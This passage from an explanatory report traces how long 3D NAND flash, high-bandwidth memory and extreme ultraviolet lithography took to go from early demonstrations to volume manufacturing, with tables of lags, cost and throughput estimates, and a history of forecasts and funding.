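| FinFET | Intel chooses tri-gate for its 22 nm process | 2008 | about 3 | – |
| Gate-all-around | Toshiba demonstrates its pillar transistor | 1988 | about 34 | about 37 |
| Gate-all-around | Samsung researchers publish a stacked-channel transistor | 2003 | about 19 | about 22 |
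| Gate-all-around | IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries show nanosheets for a 5 nm process | 2017 | about 5 | a little over 8 |

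## How long did 3D NAND and high-bandwidth memory take?

While high-k metal gates, FinFETs and gate-all-around designs changed the transistors in processors, memory makers began stacking cells and chips vertically. 3D NAND, a type of flash memory that stores files in phones and data centers, has its cells stacked in dozens of layers on a single chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of whole chips of working memory stacked right beside a processor.

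Samsung announced mass production of 3D NAND in August 2013, about ten years after researchers first described flash cells stacked on a pillar and six years after Toshiba published a practical way to make them. High-bandwidth memory first appeared in a product in June 2015, about eight years after AMD began working on stacked chips.

### Why flat flash cells stopped shrinking

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that holds electric charge. Insulation around this layer keeps the charge in place for years without power. The charge changes the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. The chip reads the cell by applying a voltage and checking whether current flows. A cell that can hold four distinct amounts of charge stores two bits, and one that can hold eight stores three. In NAND flash the cells form long strings, which saves space because neighboring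 cells need no separate connections.

Flat flash memory usually stores charge in a floating gate, a piece of conducting silicon surrounded by insulator. Dawon Kahng and Simon Sze proposed this in 1967, according to *Two‐Dimensional Flash Memory*, a recent review. A flat cell takes up about 4*F*², where *F* is the smallest width the factory can print, so halving *F* fits four times as many cells on a chip. Makers cut the price of storage for decades by shrinking *F*.

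Below about 20 nm, the cells were so close together that the charge in one disturbed its neighbors. Samsung (2013) gave this interference as the main reason for concern about a limit to shrinking. Semiconductor Engineering's *Has 3D NAND Fallen Flat* explains that the control gate, which sets the cell's voltage, also had less and less influence on the floating gate beneath it. Flat flash stopped shrinking at about 15 nm. Flash makers had been working toward a 13 nm flat process but dropped it to put their resources into 3D, the analyst Jim Handy told CIO (*Today's NAND flash has hit a development dead-end*).

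### One hole through every layer

Researchers had been trying to stack memory cells well before then. *2.4F2 memory cell technology with stacked-surrounding gate transistor (S-SGT) DRAM* (Endoh, Suzuki and colleagues, 2001), from Tohoku University in Japan, proposed stacking several cells of working memory on an upright silicon pillar, with the gates wrapped around it. *Novel ultrahigh-density flash memory* (Endoh, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2003) reported flash cells built the same way, with two on each pillar, which cut the area per bit to less than half that of the smallest NAND cell then reported. The pillar was the same kind of transistor that Toshiba had demonstrated in 1988, the forerunner of those in today's gate-all-around processors.

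By 2006 other groups had stacked complete layers of flat NAND. Tanaka, Kido and colleagues (2007), in *Bit Cost Scalable Technology with Punch and Plug Process*, estimated that with this approach the cost per bit would stop falling, or even rise, beyond three layers. Each layer needed several of the most demanding lithography steps and its own area for the transistors that drive it, and adding it ruined some of the chips.

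Tanaka and colleagues at Toshiba avoided the problem by making all the layers at once. In their method, called BiCS, the factory deposits the whole stack of alternating conducting plates and insulator, then etches holes straight down through it. It lines each hole with thin films that can hold charge and fills the middle with silicon. A memory cell forms wherever a silicon column passes through a plate, and the plate serves as the cell's control gate. At the edge of the stack, the factory cuts the plates into a staircase so that a vertical wire can reach each one.

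One lithography step defines the holes, regardless of the number of plates. Each cell in a stack of *n* control plates has an area of 6*F*²/*n*, so a factory can increase capacity by adding plates without changing *F*.

With 16 layers, Toshiba's 2009 test chip needed only a 60 nm process to reach an area of 0.00082 square micrometers per bit, according to *Pipe-shaped BiCS Flash Memory with 16 Stacked Layers and Multi-Level-Cell Operation*. A flat chip storing two bits in each 4*F*² cell would have needed features of about 20 nm to match it. Larger features also reduced the interference between cells that had been a problem in flat flash. According to *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017), cells in 3D NAND disturbed each other so little that manufacturers could go back to an older, simpler method of writing data in a single pass.

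### From Toshiba's paper to Samsung's factory

Toshiba's 2007 paper seems the best choice for the manufacturable demonstration. The company had made an array of cells with a 90 nm process, and a single vertical cell still worked after 10,000 write and erase cycles. By extrapolation, it would also keep its data for ten years. But according to *Toshiba Develops New NAND Flash Technology* (2007), the company still had to bring the technology up to the reliability of existing flash.

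A floating gate is hard to make inside a deep hole because each cell needs its own conducting piece, isolated from those above and below. Toshiba and Samsung both used a *charge trap* instead, a film of silicon nitride that holds electrons in place even though the film is continuous. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) points out that all the cells in a column share one such film. This simplifies manufacturing but lets charge leak in more directions, and a cell loses some of its charge within seconds of being written. Samsung had worked on charge-trap flash since 2006, so it already had experience with the material when it moved to the new shape.

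The silicon in the holes also needed work. In December 2007, Fukuzumi, Matsuoka and colleagues described a "macaroni" channel, a hollow tube of silicon with an insulating core, in *Optimal Integration and Characteristics of Vertical Array Devices*. The gate controls a thin tube better than a solid column, for much the same reason that it controls a thin fin better than a thick one.

The holes were probably the hardest part. By 2014 they were 40 times as deep as wide, ten times the ratio in flat NAND, and chipmakers were already asking equipment suppliers for 60 to 1. If a hole leans or narrows, the cells at the bottom behave differently from those at the top. At two bits per cell, a 128-gigabit chip with 24 layers has well over two billion holes. (Semiconductor Engineering gives 2.5 million, which looks like a slip for billion.) The layers also had to be even and clean, because a small particle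 near the bottom spoils everything above it. Brian Trafas of the inspection company KLA-Tencor told the magazine that his tools could find a defect but not which layer it was in. Engineers then had to slice the chip open and look at it under an electron microscope, which is possible in research but far too slow for production.

Samsung's version also had metal gates, whereas Toshiba's 2007 design used plates of polysilicon, which the factory deposited before making the holes. *Vertical Cell Array using TCAT(Terabit Cell Array Transistor) Technology* presented Samsung's process in 2009. The process starts with layers of silicon nitride as placeholders. After making the channels, the factory cuts slits through the stack, dissolves the nitride and fills the gaps with the remaining insulators and metal. Intel had used a temporary gate for its high-k transistors two years earlier. Samsung's method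 also let the chip erase its cells conventionally, by applying a voltage to the silicon beneath them, whereas Toshiba's cells needed a special leakage current.

Samsung announced mass production of 3D NAND on August 6, 2013, with a 24-layer chip that stored 128 gigabits, after what it called nearly ten years of research. Analysts at the Flash Memory Summit (2015), an industry conference, estimated that Samsung had been selling 3D NAND for "over 1 Year" by August 2015 and that initial yields had been below 50%. Under a strict reading of "commercial yield", volume manufacturing might therefore not have started until 2014, when Samsung introduced a 32-layer chip and consumer drives.

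Samsung's cells are also gate-all-around transistors, and they went into production almost nine years before the company's gate-all-around processors. Counting them would cut the gate-all-around lag, measured from Toshiba's pillar, from 34 years to 25. The requirements were easier to meet, though, because a memory cell can use a deposited polysilicon channel, which would be much too slow for a processor.

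### Why Toshiba published first and produced later

CDRinfo's *Toshiba Set To Begin 3D NAND Volume Production in 2014* (2013) reported that Toshiba's chief executive, Hisao Tanaka, spoke the day after Samsung's announcement and said the company planned to start volume production around the spring of 2014. He asked reporters not to think of Toshiba as half a year behind. Toshiba's engineers wrote in *Bit Cost Scalable (BiCS) technology for future ultra high density memories* (2013) that they had already established the mass production technology.

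Toshiba shipped its first 48-layer 3D NAND samples on March 26, 2015 (Toshiba, 2015). The first phase of production at its new 3D flash plant began in March 2016 (Toshiba and Western Digital, 2016), more than two and a half years after Samsung and almost nine years after Toshiba's own paper on 3D NAND.

Cost explains much of Toshiba's delay, though its engineering may also have been slower than the company admitted. According to Tom's Hardware, Toshiba had said it would not sell 3D NAND until it could compete with flat chips on cost. Ritu Shrivastava of SanDisk, Toshiba's manufacturing partner, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2014 that the first generations would not be able to do so. The partners had the smallest flat cells in the industry, at 15 nm, so they had the most to lose by switching early.

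The Flash Memory Summit estimates allow a rough check of the cost per bit. Samsung's 32-layer chip stored 128 gigabits in 69 square millimeters at three bits per cell, so at two bits per cell it would have needed about 104 square millimeters. Toshiba's flat chip stored the same amount in 139 square millimeters at two bits per cell. A 32-layer wafer cost about 70% more than a flat one, so each bit would have cost Toshiba about a quarter more in 3D than in its flat chips, even with equal yields. Samsung's flat chips were bigger, at about 174 square millimeters for 128 gigabits, so its cost per bit would have been almost the same for both.

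Going from 32 to 48 layers added only 5–10% to the cost of a wafer while cutting the area of the cells by a third. By the same calculation, 48-layer 3D chips were about 10% cheaper than Toshiba's flat chips. This ignores the parts of the chip that hold no cells, but it fits the view of Vättö (2015), in *Toshiba Announces 48-layer 128Gbit 3D NAND*, that anything under 48 layers would have been uneconomical for Toshiba. Samsung's 24-layer chip of 2013 was probably uneconomical for most uses, even at Samsung, but it lasted longer than flat flash, and some buyers of data-center drives would pay extra for that.

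Switching to 3D NAND also took factory space and money. It needs many more deposition and etching machines than flat NAND, so each square meter of clean room produces fewer wafers. According to AnandTech's *Micron 3D NAND Update*, a maker converting an existing plant has to stop production, replace the old tools and tune the whole line. Micron, the American memory maker, began high-volume production in early 2016, around the same time as Toshiba, and within a year was making more bits in 3D than in flat NAND.

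Across the industry, 3D NAND overtook flat NAND in 2017. TrendForce's *3D-NAND to Account for Over 50% of Total NAND Flash Bit Output* (April 2017) forecast that this would happen in the third quarter. TrendForce later estimated 3D NAND's share for all of 2017 at around 50% and forecast more than 70% for 2018, according to StorageNewsletter's *NAND Flash Market to Regain Balance in 2018*. Because these are estimates, the exact quarter is uncertain, but an error of more than a few months seems unlikely. The crossover came ten years after Toshiba's paper and four years after Samsung's announcement.

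### Stacks of DRAM

HBM solves a different problem, getting data to a processor quickly enough. Processors keep the data they are working on in DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor and loses it when the power goes off. Before HBM, a graphics processor (GPU) used DRAM chips in separate packages around it on the circuit board. The rate at which data can move between them, the bandwidth, is

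bandwidth = number of data wires × bits per second on each wire

AMD's Radeon R9 290X graphics card had 512 memory data wires carrying 5 gigabits per second each, or 320 gigabytes per second in total. Faster wires use more power. AMD (2016) says it concluded in 2009 that memory would use a growing share of a graphics card's fixed power budget, leaving less for computing, and that performance would stop improving at an acceptable rate in 2015 or 2016.

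HBM uses many more wires than conventional graphics memory and runs each one more slowly. AMD's first GPU with HBM had 4,096 wires, each running at 1 gigabit per second, for a total of 512 gigabytes per second. Based on AMD's efficiency figures, the memory used about 12 watts, compared with about 30 watts for the older card's lower-bandwidth memory.

An ordinary circuit board cannot fit thousands of wires between two chips, so the GPU and the memory sit side by side on an *interposer*, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. The DRAM chips are stacked to save space and keep the wires short. *Through-silicon vias* carry the signals up and down the stack. To make one, the factory etches a hole into the wafer, lines it with insulator, fills it with metal and then grinds down the back of the wafer until the metal is exposed. Tiny balls of solder called microbumps join each chip to the next.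 AMD's product had four stacks, each with four DRAM chips on a logic chip. With the GPU and the interposer, this made 22 pieces of silicon in one package.

### From stacking research to the first product

Engineers were working on stacked chips well before anyone planned HBM. As a doctoral student at Tohoku University, Kangwook Lee proposed a way to integrate chips in three dimensions, according to a biography from ISES (2025). Lee finished the doctorate in 2000, shortly before Endoh's group at the same university published its stacked memory cells, and later became a leader of SK hynix's packaging work.

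By the late 2000s the large memory makers were working on stacked memory. In June 2008 JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory chip standards, started defining stacks of DDR3, the ordinary computer memory of the time. Samsung presented a working DDR3 stack with through-silicon vias in 2009.

AMD started its die-stacking program in about 2007. Bryan Black, the AMD engineer who ran it, said the program was much broader than HBM and first aimed to combine different functions in one package (Wong 2015, *Taking a Closer Look at AMD's High Bandwidth Memory*). AMD began the memory project about a year later with several DRAM makers. SK hynix, a South Korean memory company, dates its interest in vias to 2009.

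AMD built more than 15 prototypes over eight and a half years to develop a GPU with high-bandwidth memory. In *AMD's Next Generation GPU and High Bandwidth Memory Architecture*, Macri (2015) showed how they progressed from mechanical samples, some with no working circuits, to a full-size replica of the final product. Much of the work was on reliability. Silicon and the package under it expand by different amounts when heated, which strains thousands of tiny joints. AMD's engineers repeatedly heated and cooled the assemblies, exposed them to damp, and ran current through the bumps and vias to see whether the metal would drift. They made hundreds of samples in the early stages and more than 5,000 in the last one. The final interposer measured 1,011 square millimeters, too large for a lithography machine to print in a single exposure.

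AMD may have hoped to finish sooner. The technology news site SemiAccurate published a picture of a prototype with four memory stacks in 2011 and says AMD had planned to use HBM in a GPU in 2012. The site blames the delay on both technical and non-technical causes. If its account is right, about three of the eight years were unplanned.

The companies also needed a standard. Work on it began in 2010, according to slides from The Memory Forum (2014), and JEDEC published it as *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2013) in October 2013. SK hynix announced the first HBM chip that December. AMD launched its Fiji GPU on June 16, 2015, and CDRinfo reported that the first card, the Radeon R9 Fury X, would go on sale on June 24.

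Both AMD (2015) and the trade site 3D InCites described this as high-volume production, but the numbers were modest by memory standards. HBM was expensive, the card did little to change the GPU market, and SK hynix now says the market was not quite ready. The summer of 2015 is a fair date for the start of commercial production, but very large volumes came years later, with AI accelerators.

### The Hybrid Memory Cube

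HBM competed with the Hybrid Memory Cube, whose development Micron led. Both stacked DRAM on a logic chip and used through-silicon vias to connect the layers. The main difference was that the cube connected to the processor through a few very fast links instead of HBM's thousands of slow wires, so it needed no interposer and could sit farther from the processor on an ordinary circuit board.

HBM won even though that should have made Micron's Hybrid Memory Cube easier to adopt. Daum's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* credits the JEDEC standard, which AMD and SK hynix had worked for because they thought the market would not grow without one. Micron's consortium wrote its own specification, and the cube never became an industry standard in the same sense. The HBM standard fixes the connection layout, signals and commands, but lets each manufacturer design the inside of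 the stack. GPU designers could therefore plan products around HBM and expect more than one supplier.

The standard is probably only part of the explanation. Even with the standard, HBM's high price hurt the Fury X. The cube's fast links also suited GPUs poorly, because AMD had set out to reduce the power that such links consume. HBM's interposer was expensive, but the customers who later needed the most bandwidth were willing to pay for it.

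### Does memory move faster than logic?

The table measures 3D NAND to Samsung's announcement of August 2013 and HBM to AMD's product of June 2015.

| Technology | Starting event | Date | Years to volume manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D NAND | Endoh and colleagues propose stacked DRAM cells | August 2001 | 12 |
| 3D NAND | Endoh and colleagues publish stacked flash cells | April 2003 | about 10 |
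| 3D NAND | Toshiba presents BiCS | June 2007 | about 6 |
| 3D NAND | Samsung presents its metal-gate process | 2009 | about 4 |
| HBM | Lee completes doctoral research on chip stacking | 2000 | about 15 |
| HBM | AMD begins its die-stacking program | about 2007 | about 8 |
| HBM | SK hynix begins work on vias | 2009 | about 6 |
| HBM | JEDEC publishes the standard | October 2013 | a little under 2 |

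3D NAND took ten years to get from the first stacked flash cells to volume manufacturing, compared with 22 years for the FinFET and 34 for the gate-all-around transistor. Three common explanations for why memory might move faster are that its structures are regular, its makers control the whole process, and its products follow shared standards.

Regular structures help because engineers can perfect one cell and repeat it billions of times. A flash chip can also tolerate some bad cells, because its controller corrects errors and avoids the worst blocks, while a processor with a broken circuit often has no such remedy. But faults are harder to locate in a tall stack than in a flat array, as the inspection engineers found. HBM gains less from regularity because much of the work was joining 22 pieces of silicon of several kinds.

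Control of the process is a weaker explanation. Samsung and Toshiba both controlled theirs, yet they started more than two and a half years apart. Toshiba had a reason to wait because its flat process was excellent. HBM took only about eight years, even though it needed a GPU designer, a memory maker, a separate chip factory and companies to assemble the package. Intel controlled its own process for FinFETs, yet took 22 years from Hitachi's device.

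Existing standards helped 3D NAND because a drive with the new chips plugs into the same socket as one with the old chips, so customers had nothing to redesign. HBM needed a new standard, which the companies spent about three years writing, and customers had to design their processors around it. The standard helped later, when other firms could make or use the same kind of memory.

How fast memory seems also depends on where the measurement starts. Measured from a manufacturable demonstration, 3D NAND took about six years to reach volume production, or four if the count starts with Samsung's 2009 process. High-k metal gates took a little over four years and gate-all-around transistors about five. Only the FinFET took much longer, at 12 or 13 years from Berkeley's devices. Memory was therefore not clearly faster in the later stages, where its regular cells and its makers' control of their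 factories should help most.

Much of the difference arose earlier, and is better explained by when the old technology neared its limits. Flat flash was becoming hard to shrink further within about ten years of the first stacked flash cells, while flat transistors kept improving for two decades after DELTA. Memory makers also have an unusually clear test for when to switch, because their customers mostly compare the price per bit. Samsung and Toshiba applied that test to different flat chips and arrived at different dates for switching.

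## Why did extreme ultraviolet lithography take more than thirty years?

3D NAND freed flash makers from having to print ever smaller features. Processor makers still had to, and by the 1990s they expected their lithography machines to reach a limit. The eventual replacement was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT reported the first EUV images in 1986. TSMC began volume manufacturing with EUV 33 years later, in 2019. Engineers spent much of the decade before that trying to make the light bright enough.

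### Printing with 13.5 nm light

A factory builds a chip one patterned layer at a time. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light hits it. A lithography machine then shines light on a mask carrying the layer's pattern and projects a smaller image of the pattern onto the resist. The machine exposes one rectangular field, moves the wafer and exposes the next, about a hundred times per wafer. The factory then washes away part of the resist and etches the material it covered.

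The wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be. The smallest half-pitch, or half the distance from one line to the next, is

half-pitch = *k*₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. Engineers can lower the factor *k*₁ with better masks and resists, to about 0.3 for very regular patterns, according to Kemp and Wurm (2006), in *EUV lithography*. The best machines before EUV used light of 193 nm and raised the NA to 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. With a *k*₁ of 0.31, they could print a half-pitch of about 44 nm. An EUV machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33 could reach about 13 nm with the same *k*₁. (Intel took a version with a higher NA into volume manufacturing in July 2026, according to Evertiq.)

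Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass. The light has to travel through a vacuum, and mirrors have to replace the lenses and even the usual transparent mask. Ordinary mirrors absorb EUV too, so manufacturers stack dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometers thick. Each boundary reflects a little light, and the layers are spaced so that the reflections add up. The best such mirrors still lose about 30% of the light. If each mirror reflects 67%, only about 2% is left after ten reflections. The mirrors in the first machines also had to match their intended shape to within 0.08 nm on average, less than the width of an atom.

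### From the first images to the first machines

Hecht (2023), in *Hiroo Kinoshita*, recounts that Kinoshita got the idea for extreme ultraviolet lithography from Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee's paper on the first multilayer mirrors. The audience at the Japan Society of Applied Physics did not believe his 1986 results. Bits&Chips' *The prehistory of EUV* dates the real beginning of the field to a second attempt in 1989, the year NTT published images of features 500 nm wide.

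American researchers met the same disbelief. Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presented a proposal for EUV lithography in 1988 and went home "vowing never to talk about EUV lithography again", according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by the Dutch machine maker ASML. A week later Bill Brinkman of Bell Labs called him, and later persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund research at Livermore and Sandia. Bell Labs printed 50 nm features in 1990. In 1996 Sandia made the first working device with a layer patterned by EUV.

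By then Intel was worried, and its research director, John Carruthers, concluded that it had to bet a billion dollars on EUV and bring in the rest of the industry. Andy Grove, who ran Intel, pounded the table in anger, but Gordon Moore saw no alternative. In September 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola set up a company, EUV LLC, to pay for work at three national laboratories. EUV LLC completed a full-scale prototype in 2001.

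ASML started its own program in 1997 and began working with EUV LLC two years later. In 2006 it shipped two research machines, one to the Belgian research center imec and one to Albany, New York, where engineers made the first full-field EUV test chips in 2008. The first pre-production machine, the NXE:3100, went to Samsung at the end of 2010.

### Making light from tin

The consortium had considered six kinds of light source. The one eventually adopted, a plasma made by firing a laser at tin, had initially ranked last.

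In ASML's light source, a nozzle sends 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometers wide, across a vacuum chamber. A first laser pulse spreads each droplet into a larger, thinner target. A much stronger pulse then heats the tin into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which gives off EUV light. A curved mirror gathers the light and focuses it through a small opening into the rest of the machine. Engineers measure the source's power at this opening. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) calculates that getting 200 watts through the opening takes more than 20 kilowatts of laser power, and that only a little over half a watt of those 200 watts reaches the wafer.

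The first pulse made a big difference because a tin droplet is much smaller than the laser's smallest focal spot, and liquid tin is too dense to make a good target. The machines customers were using in 2011 had no first pulse. They delivered about 8 kilowatts of laser power to the droplets and turned 0.8% of it into EUV, or 64 watts before losses. By 2013, a better laser and the extra pulse had raised these figures to 12 kilowatts and 2.5%, or 300 watts. Usable power rose by a similar factor, from 10 to 50 watts.

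Tin also landed on the collector. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) reports that in early 2011 a collector lost 10% of its reflectivity after two billion pulses, or about eleven hours at 50,000 pulses a second. Engineers added protective coatings and filled the chamber with low-pressure hydrogen, which slows the flying tin and reacts with tin already on the collector, forming a gas that pumps can remove. By 2017 they had shown collectors lasting more than 100 billion pulses, or over three weeks of continuous firing.

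### How watts set wafers per hour

A fab pays for an expensive machine by running many wafers through it. Kemp and Wurm give a simple formula for the number:

wafers per hour = 3,600 / (overhead + exposure time)

The time needed per wafer is the exposure time plus the overhead, which is the time spent moving, aligning and focusing the wafer. The exposure time rises with the dose, the energy that the resist needs per square centimeter, and falls with the power of the source. Planners in 2002 assumed a resist that needed 5 millijoules per square centimeter (mJ/cm²) and a source of 115 watts, which gave an exposure time of 9 seconds. With 27 seconds of overhead, each wafer would take 36 seconds, and output would be 100 wafers an hour. With a 10 mJ/cm² resist, the exposure would take 18 seconds and output would fall to 80 wafers an hour.

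The same formula works surprisingly well for machines built a decade later. ASML's tests used a dose of 20 mJ/cm², so the exposure time should be

9 s × (20 / 5) × (115 W / power)

The exposure time per wafer is about 33 seconds at 125 watts and about 17 at 246 watts. In 2016 ASML reported 85 wafers an hour at 125 watts, or 42 seconds per wafer. In 2018 it reported 140 an hour at 246 watts, or just under 26 seconds. Subtracting the exposure times leaves an overhead of about 9 seconds in both cases. The close match may be partly luck, since the optics had changed since 2002, but it suggests that the formula is good enough to estimate how many wafers an hour each power level allowed.

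The table uses 9 seconds of overhead and a dose of 20 mJ/cm² throughout. Most of the power figures up to early 2016 come from Fomenkov and colleagues, and the 2012 figure comes from Farrar and colleagues.

| Date | Source power (watts) | Where | Share of 250 watts | Calculated wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10 | customers' sites | 4% | 9 |
| 2012 | 20 | customers' sites | 8% | 17 |
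| 2013 | 50 | development machines | 20% | 39 |
| mid-2014 | just over 40 | first NXE:3300 machines with the extra pulse | 16% | 32 |
| about 2015 | 80 | a customer's site | 32% | 59 |
| early 2016 | 210 | development machine, for one hour | 84% | 125 |
| July 2017 | 250 | ASML demonstration | 100% | 141 |
| 2019 | over 250 | TSMC, in daily use | over 100% | over 141 |

IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography Is Brightening Up* (2016) reports that ASML had long treated a 250-watt light source as what chipmakers needed before they would adopt EUV for high-volume production. This was partly because of cost, since an EUV machine had to be fast enough to beat several passes through a cheaper 193 nm machine. The 193 nm machines processed about 200 wafers an hour with a 90-watt source, and chipmakers could keep using them by splitting a layer's pattern across several exposures. Samsung (2018) said this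 took up to four masks for a layer that EUV could print with one.

The machines exposed fewer wafers than calculated because they often stood idle. At 80 watts, one customer's machine could expose 1,000 wafers in a day, according to a conference abstract published by SPIE, the optics society. That is about 42 an hour, compared with a calculated 59. In 2012 the light sources were available only about 70% of the time, and a droplet generator held enough tin for about a week. Bits&Chips reported that the first production source was available about 90% of the time, which was still less than chipmakers were used to.

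The power of EUV light sources has kept rising. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* (2026) describes a 1,000-watt source that fires at 100,000 droplets a second. ASML has not yet assigned this source to a particular machine.

### Resists, masks and pellicles

EUV sources needed more power partly because of the resist. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains only about a fourteenth as many photons. With so few, one small spot may by chance receive noticeably more than its neighbor, which leads to rough lines, missing holes or lines that merge. A higher dose evens out the exposure but takes longer. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) used a baseline dose of 36 mJ/cm² for 7 nm chips, seven times what planners had assumed in 2002. At that dose, a 250-watt source with 9 seconds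 of overhead per wafer gives only about 93 wafers an hour.

Resist makers also needed EUV machines to test new formulas, but hardly any existed until about 2004. By 2006 they had access to four small ones, each able to expose only a tiny field.

Mask defects were another problem, because a particle buried under the mirror layers can spoil the pattern even when it barely disturbs the surface. Kemp and Wurm describe a particle 25 nm across that raised a bump only 1.5 nm high. Inspection tools using visible light could not find it, but it changed the width of a printed line by 20%. The obvious answer was to inspect masks with EUV light, but commercial tools that could do this for patterned masks appeared only shortly before 2020. Samsung developed its own inspection tool.

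Even a perfect mask can pick up dust. On older masks, a transparent film called a pellicle holds dust far enough from the pattern that it stays out of focus and does not print. EUV light has to cross the film twice, on its way to the mask and back, and any film absorbs some of it. Machines first exposed wafers through full-size pellicles in about 2015. In 2020 pellicles were on sale but still let through so little light that they slowed the machines considerably.

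### The start of volume manufacturing

Samsung announced on October 18, 2018, that it had begun making wafers with EUV in its 7 nm process, but it called this "initial" production and expected a new line for high-volume customers by 2020. TSMC (2019) dates volume production of its first EUV process, N7+, to the second quarter of 2019, with yields close to those of its older 7 nm process. That October, it said that customers' products were reaching the market in high volume. Samsung seems to have started first, but TSMC's date better fits the definition of volume manufacturing, so the lags below run to the second quarter of 2019.

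| Starting event | Date | Years to volume manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Kinoshita reports the first EUV images | 1986 | about 33 |
| Sandia makes the first working device patterned with EUV | 1996 | about 23 |
| EUV LLC completes its full-scale prototype | 2001 | about 18 |
| ASML ships its two research machines | 2006 | about 13 |
| ASML ships a pre-production machine to Samsung | late 2010 | about 8½ |
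| ASML ships its first production model | early 2013 | a little over 6 |

The 2006 machines are probably the best choice for EUV's manufacturable demonstration, because a company that sold lithography machines built them to print full fields. The 2001 prototype was a single machine in a national laboratory. The 2006 machines were still far too slow for volume manufacturing, with a specification of four wafers an hour. High-k metal gates, gate-all-around transistors and 3D NAND each took about four to six years to get from this stage to volume manufacturing. EUV took 13, about the same as the FinFET.

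Chipmakers did not need EUV in the early years. In 1986 they were still printing with mercury lamps and had several easier wavelengths left to try.

### Forecasts and what happened

When EUV LLC started in 1997, Intel's *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997) gave "early next decade" as the target for production. In 2001 EUV LLC's program director, Chuck Gwyn, was aiming for widespread manufacturing in 2005, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Extreme ultraviolet lithography prototype unveiled*. In 2003, according to Microprocessor Report, Intel planned to use EUV at its 32 nm node in 2009, perhaps earlier. IBM refused to name a date because it saw too many uncertainties.

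Wally Rhines, then head of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, collected the industry's later predictions for a 2014 talk, and Paul McLellan reported them on the trade site SemiWiki. The table compares these predictions with TSMC's start in 2019.

| Forecast made | Expected production | Expected wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Slip (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | early 2000s | about 5 | 22 | about 17 |
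| 2001 | 2005 | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| 2003 | 2009 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| 2005 | 2011 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| 2006 | 2013 | 7 | 13 | 6 |

Between 2003 and 2006, the expected date for volume production moved back four years. The forecasts became more accurate, but even in 2006 the actual wait was almost twice as long as forecast. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV program, once predicted that volume production would begin in 2006 and later admitted he was off by 13 years.

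Most of these predictions came from companies that wanted EUV to succeed, and a company that wants suppliers to prepare for a new technology has to give them a date. Pessimists also predicted badly. McLellan wrote in 2014 that EUV was "not happening" and would never work economically, but TSMC proved otherwise five years later.

ASML's shorter-term forecasts suggest that the light source was the main cause of delay. Stoeldraijer (2009) expected the first production model, the NXE:3300, to ship in the first quarter of 2012, and it shipped one year late. The light source fell much further behind schedule. In 2010 ASML expected more than 100 watts from its pre-production machines by the end of that year, and 125 wafers an hour from more than 250 watts in 2012, according to Semiconductor Digest's *ASML's pre-production EUV tool achieves first light*. Customers got 10 watts in 2011. ASML reached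 125 wafers an hour in July 2017 (New Electronics, *Power source problem solved for EUV*), about five years late.

Chipmakers could wait because their existing method kept working. They had expected to need EUV at 45 nm, then at 28 nm and then at 16 or 14 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV*, but each time they managed with 193 nm light. Intel's 2003 plan therefore turned out not to commit the company to EUV in the way its 2004 decision committed it to high-k metal gates.

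### Who paid

Governments supported the early research, and companies paid for most of what followed. The US Department of Energy ran a national EUV program from 1994 to 1996. (The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The Importance of Federal Semiconductor R&D Funding*, a lobbying paper, adds that EUV became commercially viable in 2000, which is 19 years too early.) The members of EUV LLC then spent $250 million of private money between 1997 and 2002, at the time the largest industry investment in a Department of Energy research project.

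In 2012 ASML asked its biggest customers for help, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to its research over five years and to buy 23% of the company for another €3.85 billion (ASML, 2012). ASML passed the money from the share sale on to its other shareholders, so none of it paid for research. Some of the research money was for machines that could handle 450 mm wafers. Intel contributed €829 million of it, or 60%, and hoped to bring both EUV and 450 mm technology forward by as much as two years (Intel, 2012). TSMC and Samsung, which contributed €276 million each, were the first to manufacture with EUV.

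ASML also bought Cymer, the Californian company that made the light source, in 2013. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, ASML, Intel, Samsung, TSMC and others spent a total of $10 billion to $17 billion making EUV commercially viable. The customers' 2012 research funding, worth about $1.7 billion at the time, was 10–17% of that total.

### An outlier or the right comparison?

EUV could be an outlier. The FinFET reused most of a factory's equipment, while EUV needed a new light source, optics, masks and resists, as well as a vacuum, all at once. EUV LLC worked with more than 40 American suppliers to make sure every important part would be available. Most new technologies require fewer changes, so their developers might reasonably expect a shorter wait.

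A technology that needs many new suppliers may face the same kind of delay as EUV, which is one of the few well-documented cases to learn from. How useful EUV is as a guide to other technologies depends largely on whether it was late because of one exceptionally hard part or because so many parts had to improve together.

There is good evidence that the light source was the single hard part. ASML had expected the optics to be the biggest problem, but its partner Zeiss solved that fairly early. The machine itself was only a year late. Chipmakers started production before they had good pellicles, but they could not start without the light source.

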